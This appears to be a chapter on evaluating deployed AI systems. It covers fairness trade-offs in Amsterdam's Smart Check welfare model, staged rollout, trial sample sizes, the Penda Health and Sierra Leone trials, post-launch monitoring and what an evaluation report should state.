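An evaluator who has an institution's records can compare how often a system wrongly flags people in different groups. Several reasonable ways of doing this can give different results about which group the system treats worse. A good example is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam used to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, altered it and tried it on real applicants, and also ran tests on it for journalists.

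### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), but they can still delay money the applicant needs. In 2019 the city began designing an AI system called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than the caseworkers showed.

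The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but the number of addresses could still partly reveal who is a migrant if migrants move more often. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which kinds of application had needed investigating. It then scored each new application, and those scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

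*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes three steps after a flag, each done by a different employee: one checked whether the application really needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision. Because a flag did not lead straight to a refusal, the main harm to measure was an unnecessary investigation.

### Counting right and wrong flags

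Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model. "Innocent" here means that the application did not need investigating. The other applications were not necessarily fraudulent, since some may have contained only a mistake.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
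| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of innocent applicants (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

These rates are enough to work out what happened to every 100 applicants. Of 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 34.58, 13.70 of them wrongly and 20.88 rightly. The 13.70 were 25.86% of the innocent applicants, so about 53 applicants were innocent (13.70 ÷ 0.2586) and the applications of the other 47 needed investigating. The model therefore missed about 26 of those 47 and correctly left about 39 innocent applicants unflagged.

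| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Needed investigating, but not flagged | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Innocent and not flagged | 39.3 | 22.6 |

Innocent non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. These results differ because about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the share had been 47% in both groups and the model had been just as good at telling cases apart, about 45% of its non-Dutch flags would have been wrong, and all four measures would have agreed on which group was treated worse.

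The 47% and 60% do not describe everyone who applies for welfare in Amsterdam, because the city built its training data from past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

The choice of measure also changes the size of the gap. Non-Dutch people were 29% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged when all applicants are counted, and 70% more likely when only innocent applicants are counted. The phrase "more likely to be wrongly flagged" could mean either, so an evaluator should always state which group of people the percentage refers to.

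### Why the measures conflict

Four quantities are tied together in any system that flags people:

- the underlying rate, *p*: the share of a group whose cases need investigating
- the detection rate, *D*: the share of those cases that the system flags
- the precision, *V*: the share of flags that are right
- the false positive rate, *F*: the share of innocent people whom the system flags

The right flags make up *p* × *D* of the group, and the wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × *F*. Precision gives the ratio between them, because there are (1 − *V*) ÷ *V* wrong flags for every right one. Therefore (1 − *p*) × *F* = *p* × *D* × (1 − *V*) ÷ *V*, and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) gives:

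*F* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) ÷ *V*] × *D*

For Dutch applicants, the underlying rate was 47.0%, the precision 60.4% and the detection rate 20.9 ÷ 47.0, or 44.4%. The equation gives (47.0 ÷ 53.0) × (39.6 ÷ 60.4) × 44.4%, or 25.8%. The published rate is 25.86%, and the difference comes from rounding. For non-Dutch applicants, (59.7 ÷ 40.3) × (33.3 ÷ 66.7) × 59.2% gives 43.9%, which also matches the published rate.

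In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

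The resulting theorem is narrower than people often suggest. It applies when a system makes some right flags and some wrong ones in each of two groups, and the underlying rate *p* differs between them. Precision, detection rate and false positive rate then can't all be equal across the groups. If precision and detection rate are equal, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the only part of the equation that still differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. All three measures can be equal if the underlying rates are equal or the system never flags anyone wrongly.

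*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the predicted outcome is equally common in both groups, a system can't meet all three of these conditions: a given score means the same probability of the outcome in both groups, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both, and so do people who don't. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing a model with caseworkers would not avoid the trade-off.

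Any two of Chouldechova's three measures can still be equal, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out for precision and detection rate, but the third may then be very unequal. If Smart Check had had the same precision and detection rate for non-Dutch applicants as it had for Dutch applicants, it would still have flagged 43% of innocent non-Dutch people and 26% of innocent Dutch people. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS, with equal precision and false positive rates across groups, would have missed about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend.

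The theorem rules out closing all the gaps completely, but they can all shrink at once. Suppose better data had let Smart Check flag 36 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 12 of them wrongly, and 47 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 points to about 12, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong from 6 points to about 4. The gaps in the other two measures and in the detection rate would also shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorem in writing that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another".

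Small gaps between groups may be acceptable in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated which combinations of error rates are possible if each measure may differ by up to 5 percentage points. They found many when the groups' underlying rates were less than 20 points apart, as they were in the Smart Check data. But a model with 15 inputs may not be able to achieve a combination that is mathematically possible. In experiments on real data, the researchers searched for suitable selections of people using the known outcomes, which a city doesn't have when someone applies. Even with those outcomes, they found none for one Ukrainian exam, where the underlying rates for rural and urban pupils were 18 points apart.

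### Choosing a measure

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden, and that groups should share that burden equally. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The city's measure can miss unfair treatment when the share of applicants who should be flagged is high and differs between groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70 of every 100 applicants in both groups, the city would have counted it as fair. But only about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants were innocent, so 34% of those innocent applicants would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of innocent Dutch applicants.

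This matters much less among ordinary applicants, because most of them are innocent. Suppose 7% of one group and 5% of another need investigating, and the model wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in each group. The false positive rates are 10.8% and 10.5%. The city's measure is also easier to calculate, since it requires investigation results only for the people the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, an evaluator must also know how many of the people it did not flag were innocent.

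The right measure depends on what happens to people after the system flags them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and false positive rates for decisions about detention. A Smart Check flag was formally only a request for a second look, but this could include a home visit, so the false positive rate seems the better guide to the harm. People on welfare are well placed to judge how serious that harm is and should help choose the measure.

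As with gaps between languages, equality alone can be misleading. In an example from the same book, the system lowers its flagging threshold for the group with fewer wrong flags until that group's false positive rate matches the other group's. The gap closes because more innocent people get flagged, and nobody is better off.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

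The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases as worth investigating, an average of 52.5. A common method gives each of the 60 a weight of 52.5 ÷ 60, or 0.875, and each of the 45 a weight of 52.5 ÷ 45, or about 1.17. It adjusts the remaining cases in each group in the opposite direction. Both groups then have the same weighted share of cases worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a foreign background as suspicious.

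In the city's test, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and that gap grew substantially. Parents who cared for children full-time had also been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city told reporters that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

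Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in writing that correcting a bias against migrants overall could still leave one against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal areas. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since two categories each for gender, nationality and parenthood, with three age bands, already make 24 groups. Bell and colleagues show that underlying rates differ at least as much between combined groups as between the broader ones, which makes it harder to keep all the gaps small.

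### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first version. Investigations increased instead of falling, and they were hardly any more likely to find a real problem than investigations started by caseworkers.

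The increase probably came from the threshold. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so it overestimated how many applications needed investigation. If its original error rates for Dutch applicants had held and only 7 in 100 applications had needed investigating, it would have flagged 27 of every 100 people, 24 of them wrongly. The pilot did not go that badly, but the calculation shows how a model can look useful in a test and still cause many needless investigations in practice. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of needless investigations.

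The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city had not tried to correct for gender. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from the people staff had investigated before.

The gap between women and men could also be due to chance, and how likely that is depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women out of the same totals, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 8.4 points, and chance would be a less likely explanation. The relative gap is about 22% in both cases, so evaluators should publish the counts as well.

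Sources differ on the project's dates. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023 for the pilot and September 2023 as the end date, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August for the pilot in its methodology. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the project. But Lighthouse Reports writes in an overview that the city shelved it in the fall of 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. The reporters sent their first request in January 2023, so 2024 is probably a mistake for 2023.

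### How far to trust the numbers

Every figure in the tables depends on caseworkers having correctly labelled which applications needed investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test using their labels would have counted some of its mistakes as correct.

A few wrong labels could change the result. According to the investigators, the model rightly flagged about 35 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. If the investigators were wrong about four of those 35, the share of non-Dutch flags that were wrong would rise from 33% to 41%. That would exceed the Dutch share, reversing the only measure that was worse for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would also rise, to 49%.

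The figures for people the model did not flag are even less reliable. In the trial on earlier applications, investigators rechecked only the flagged ones, so an application with a problem that both the caseworker and the model had missed would count as innocent. To find such cases, an evaluator could give investigators a random sample of unflagged applications mixed with flagged ones, with scores, names and nationalities removed where possible. The investigators should review only the paperwork, because a home visit made for the test would cause the harm the test is meant to measure.

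A larger dataset can also hide differences within it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. Overall, men and women had almost the same results. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's, just below the 0.80 that US guidelines use as a warning sign. The rate for non-binary candidates was 0.295 times men's, but the sample included only 285 of them. The data didn't include qualifications, so these ratios can't show whether equally qualified people had different chances.

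Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the Barcelona records, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing only the people in the records would not have revealed this, so evaluators should first compare the records with the population the service is meant to reach. The gap in shortlisting between men and women also fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have been a poor guide to the other.

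### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Amsterdam also measured the bias of the caseworkers the model was meant to replace, which few institutions do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch people. After reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers on the old applications. The Algorithm Register entry, last updated in September 2025, still presents this as an advantage and does not mention the pilot's results.

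In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers had been. To tell which was more biased, the city would have needed both to screen the same applications independently. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, which left the city with nothing to compare. The register supports the second account, since it describes an employee checking applications after the model had labelled them.

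Discussing Lighthouse Reports' findings, the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the goal should be better outcomes than the existing procedure gives, because disparities cannot all be zero. By that standard, a biased model might still be worth using if it led to fewer people being wrongly investigated in every group. Smart Check did not meet this standard either, since the number of investigations rose and they were hardly more likely to be justified.

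### Should Amsterdam have built it?

Testing arguably worked in this case. The city set goals for the model, found that the model had missed them and stopped the pilot after about 1,600 applications. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where such checks were missing, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. His request was reasonable with regard to the threshold, but nobody had shown that the new biases could be fixed.

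The other reading is that Amsterdam should never have started the project. The city's Participation Council, which includes people on welfare, helped to get age and some other inputs removed, but in March 2022 it asked the city to drop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better pilot would not have answered this objection, which is about whether the city may treat everyone who asks for help as a possible suspect. Tests can show how many innocent people a system would affect, but elected representatives have to decide whether to use such a system. Amsterdam's city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

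The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Stopping the project protected applicants from a model that didn't work, but returned them to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

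De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation, and the most important comparison between groups would be how many eligible people the system missed in each.

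## Testing a system in use

Amsterdam's welfare model appeared fairer than the city's caseworkers when tested on old applications, but in the live pilot its biases reversed and investigations increased. Tests on past cases or prepared questions leave out much of what determines whether a tool helps people, such as what they ask it and what they do with the answer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists and other experts, therefore concludes that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model.

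### Why good answers may not help

Samiksha's partner organisations had warned that people rarely give full information at first. The clinic's chatbot might therefore give good advice to a tester who lists every symptom but poor advice to a parent who mentions only some.

People may also ignore good advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinicians an AI tool that shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem in their notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought 716 of these 1,000 decisions were not clinically justified.

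Relying too much on a tool causes different problems. The United Nations panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave hints did 127% better. But the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed when the researchers later tested what students had learned, a problem that practice scores alone would have missed.

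Even when people follow an AI system's advice, it helps them only if the services they need next are available. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and the panel notes that an existing care network made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Without that network, the same screening would mostly give people diagnoses without treatment. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* therefore argues for process evaluations, which check whether staff and managers do what the tool needs them to do.

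### From silent running to routine use

An institution can limit the damage from a bad tool by exposing people to it gradually.

| Stage | Question it answers | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the system answers real questions, but nobody acts on its answers | Can it cope with the cases that really arrive? | Dangerous errors exceed a limit set in advance |
| Supervised pilot: a few people use it and staff check every answer | How do people use it, and what goes wrong? | A dangerous answer gets past the checker |
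| Randomised or staggered trial: chance decides who gets it, or who gets it first | Are people better off than they would be without it? | An independent board finds harm at a planned review |
| Continued monitoring: everyone can use it and staff check a sample | Does it still work as the model and its users change? | Errors or serious incidents pass a set threshold |

During silent running, the clinic's patients would send their questions to the night nurse as usual, while the chatbot drafted answers she couldn't see. A doctor would later grade both sets of answers without knowing which were the chatbot's. The clinic must decide beforehand what to do if the chatbot flags an emergency that the nurse has missed. Someone should check its urgent warnings straight away, even though this means the run is no longer completely silent.

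In the pilot, the nurse would approve each answer before a patient saw it. If she approves 200 in a row, each within seconds, she probably isn't reading them. The evaluator can test this by adding a few wrong answers and blocking them from reaching patients.

A trial needs a comparison group because most fevers go away without any advice. In a staggered trial, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but in random order. This suits a ministry that has already promised the tool to everyone, though the analysis must allow for other changes during the rollout, such as the start of the malaria season. The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) also covers quasi-experimental methods, which can be used when random assignment is impossible. These methods compare similar groups that formed in some other way.

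Evaluators have to set the rule for stopping a trial before results come in. If an evaluator checks the data five times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, a tool with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. Early reviews therefore need a stricter threshold. In the Penda trial, an independent safety board held its first review after 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. The researchers set no formal rule for ending the trial early if the tool was working well.

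### The four levels used in development work

Organisations that build AI tools for lower-income countries often follow a different sequence. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, has four levels, each with a minimum evaluation:

- **Model:** does the AI system perform as intended? Experts review its answers to at least 30 to 50 realistic questions, with at least one measure of safety.
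- **Product:** do people use it and come back? The team counts both and tests improvements.
- **User:** does it change what people think, feel or do? The team combines a measure from the logs with a short survey, and checks both against something outside the product.
- **Impact:** does it improve health, learning or income? The team compares users with a group that doesn't have the product.

J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to ask for the fourth level too early. A trial of a tool that nobody opens would waste money. But the framework has no silent-running stage, so the first real users may be using a product that has passed only a small test. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers to 50 test questions could still give them nearly 6% of the time. A health service should add silent running before the second level.

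FarmerChat, an advice service from the organisation Digital Green, shows how the levels work in practice. It reaches about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote. At the first level, further training raised the average share of correct responses the model retrieved in one crop test from 0.26 to above 0.5. At the second, removing a lengthy registration form increased completed sign-ups by 21%. At the third, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the advice, which would help them only if the advice was correct.

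For the fourth level, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income. Digital Green has reached well over a million farmers but has not yet learned from a trial whether the service improves their harvests.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the clinic's chatbot now serves a whole region and has answered 300 test questions without a dangerous error. Its rate of dangerous errors could still be about 1%, since a chatbot with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing the test (0.99³⁰⁰). At 100,000 queries a month, that could mean 1,000 dangerous answers a month.

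If a test finds no failures, evaluators can estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of questions. The chatbot would have to answer 30,000 questions without a dangerous answer to bring the limit down to 10 dangerous answers a month. Few evaluators can grade that many, so they should test the most dangerous topics separately and keep checking real conversations after launch. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones patients ask.

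Trials face another problem when they assign the tool to whole clinics. Patients at one clinic share the same staff and local diseases, so, like extra recordings by the same speaker in an accent test, each extra patient adds less information. The within-clinic correlation measures this likeness. It is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients at different ones, and 1 if they all have the same result. Evaluators use it to calculate the design effect, the number by which they must divide the sample:

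Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × within-clinic correlation

With 40 clinics, 50 patients in each and a within-clinic correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 2,000 patients therefore give about as much information as 580 unrelated patients. Doubling the number of patients per clinic raises this effective sample size only to about 670, and adding more patients from the same 40 clinics could never raise it above 800. Spreading the original 2,000 patients over 80 clinics would raise it to about 910.

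### Penda's clinics

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda, a tool called AI Consult reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda had to refine an early version so that it would intervene at important moments without tiring clinicians with alerts. OpenAI and Penda published the study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

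The later randomised trial measured what happened to patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and doctors who didn't know which group each patient was in decided whether treatment had failed. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering from a missed diagnosis.

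Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients had a clinician with AI and only 24 had one without, so the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics.

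The adjusted result is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, which is closer to what they found, would have taken roughly 32,000 patients. Detecting a difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would have taken more than 100,000. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. It found no safety problem, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

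AI Consult clearly improved the clinicians' notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had access to the tool. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, so the improvement doesn't prove that patients received better care. The United Nations panel writes that Kenyan studies of similar tools "demonstrated improved outcomes", but this trial does not confirm that patients' health improved.

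A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her account is compatible with the trial, because a tool can make a large difference in a few visits and barely change the average.

The tool cost about $0.04 per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower in the AI group. The researchers decided to make this comparison only after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and supporting the tool. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

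Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool might help more at a weaker clinic, or less if nobody there has time to read the alerts. The model, GPT-4o, was also dated by the time the results appeared in the summer of 2026. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the trial, had announced the trial in March 2025.

### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

A school trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), found a clearer benefit. It included 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, half the classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which asks questions and gives hints, in two of their four weekly lessons. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile.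 The 95% interval was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

Google tested its own product but hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the maths tests. The report equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Pupils there often learn little in a year, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds.

Stronger pupils benefited more. The gain was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average, and smaller by the same amount for each one below. By that estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A ministry that wants to help struggling pupils should therefore be cautious about relying on the average result.

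*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the trial's registration (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), describes a plan for field staff to be in the schools daily to support teachers, keep tablets charged and fix problems. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the result can't separate Gemini's effect from that of tablets, work in pairs and extra help. The same teachers taught both kinds of class, and some said Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. If they used these in the comparison classes, the trial would have understated the benefit.

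### Would a Swedish result hold elsewhere?

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

A country with very few radiologists might gain more from that saving, but it can't assume the same result. Without the AI, it may have only one tired reader or no screening at all, and its X-ray machines and patients may differ from Sweden's. Running the AI silently on local scans would show whether it still recognises cancers. Even if it does, the country would still need surgeons and cancer drugs. The United Nations panel found that AI in health has generally produced measurable benefits where referral,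 clinical capacity and follow-up care already existed.

### Watching the system after launch

An institution can monitor a system through three kinds of record, each of which leaves people out.

| Record | What it can show | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What people asked, which version answered and whether staff overruled it | People who never used the system, and what happened to users afterwards |
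| Complaints | Harms that people noticed | People who don't know the answer was wrong, fear reprisals or can't use the complaints form |
| Incident reports | Serious failures that staff, companies or journalists recorded | People whose harm nobody linked to AI, or who live where nobody collects reports |

Such records can underrepresent some groups, as FarmerChat's logs do. Only 35% of its users are women, and the Center for Global Development reports that queries rose by 31% when a phone company waived data charges. Before the waiver, some of the poorest farmers' questions were probably missing from the logs because asking them cost too much.

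IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) suggests that ministries track measures such as consultation time and how often staff overrule a system. These figures are available quickly but are easy to misread. If nurses overrule a clinic's chatbot half as often as last year, the chatbot may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking its answers. The clinic needs a doctor to grade a random sample of answers to find out.

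The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents. These are useful for learning what can go wrong, but a count of incidents does not show how often a system fails per use. If reports double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may have used it. The United Nations panel also notes that developers may be unable to see how people use downloaded models.

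A parent whom the chatbot wrongly reassured may never complain, so the clinic should also phone a random sample of patients a few days later, as the Penda researchers did. The clinic should draw part of the sample from the reception desk's records to include patients who never used the chatbot.

### Consent, privacy and changing models

The Penda researchers obtained written consent from patients before their consultations and told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians. They excluded anyone who needed emergency care or lacked the mental capacity to consent, so the trial can't show how the tool affects those patients. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, which left oversight to ethics committees, other authorities and the safety board.

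People who refuse the chatbot at the clinic should still be able to reach the nurse, because consent would mean little if a worried parent had to accept the chatbot or get no help. The clinic should also tell patients whether staff will read their conversations later. Penda removed names and other identifiers from notes before sending them to the model, and Google did the same with pupils' conversations before analysing them. Software that does this automatically may miss Hausa names or village names, so a Hausa speaker should check a sample under strict rules on access.

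Developers may update a model in the middle of a trial. The Penda trial specified a single release of GPT-4o. Google let the schools in its trial move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro after six weeks, as ordinary schools would have done. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the time the result is published. Allowing updates is more realistic but makes it unclear which model produced the effect. The Center for Global Development recommends recording every version and keeping a comparison group without the product.

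Evaluators cannot run a full trial after every update. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests starting with one full trial, comparing later versions in smaller experiments, and repeating the full trial once the product, its users or the world has changed enough. For a health product, the smaller experiments may have to measure a substitute for patients' health, such as whether they understood the advice, which is useful only if it predicts their health.

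### Harms too slow or too widespread for a trial

Two weeks of follow-up can't show whether clinicians who rely on AI for years lose the ability to manage without it, a possibility Agweyu and colleagues raise themselves. An evaluator could test this by having clinicians diagnose standard cases without AI before they start using the tool and again each year. The same issue arises in tutoring. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a study of a short programme in Nigeria, lists long-term effects among the open questions.

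Dependence can be harder to see because a system's early effects may be good, and a short trial might record only those. The United Nations panel reports that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact, but that chatbots designed to keep people engaged can encourage overreliance.

Even a long trial can miss wider effects on jobs and pay. The clinic's records would show that it had cut the night nurse's post, but not what happened to nurses' pay once every clinic had done the same, because nurses in the trial and outside it compete for the same jobs. Measuring this requires national statistics, which can conflict. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel says statistical agencies will need better access to developers'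 data to measure such changes.

The panel concludes that existing evidence on how AI affects people and societies offers "snapshots" but not "the cumulative trajectory". Governments may have to act before better evidence exists, and the panel's first full report is not due until 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Institutions can at least make later studies possible. Before the clinic switches on its chatbot, it should record how many calls the night nurse takes, how many patients she refers to hospital and how they fare, because those figures will be almost impossible to reconstruct in five years.

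## Publishing results and making someone answer for them

If the evaluator finds that the clinic's chatbot gives dangerous answers, the clinic, its supplier and its patients need a report they can check, and somebody needs a reason to act on it. Most institutions and companies are free to ignore such a report. A few laws require them to assess their systems or publish the results, but these laws have had mixed success.

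### What a report should contain

An invented report on the chatbot shows the minimum a reader needs.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Release 4.2, tested from 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Access route | The public chat window, without an account |
| Languages and dialects | Hausa as people write it in Kano, Nigeria; no Hausa from Niger |
| Test items | 300 questions by 30 parents, with 60 chosen at random and published |
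| Graders | Two Hausa-speaking doctors, who agreed on 94% of answers; a third settled the rest |
| Result and uncertainty | 9 dangerous answers (3%), with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Funding | The state health ministry; nothing from the supplier |
| Supplier's reply | Accepts seven of the errors and disputes two |
| Decision | Keep the chatbot closed to patients, because the clinic had set a limit of 1% |

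The supplier's reply lets readers work out whether the dispute affects the decision. If the supplier is right about both answers, the rate falls to 2.3% (interval about 1.1% to 4.7%), which is still above the clinic's limit.

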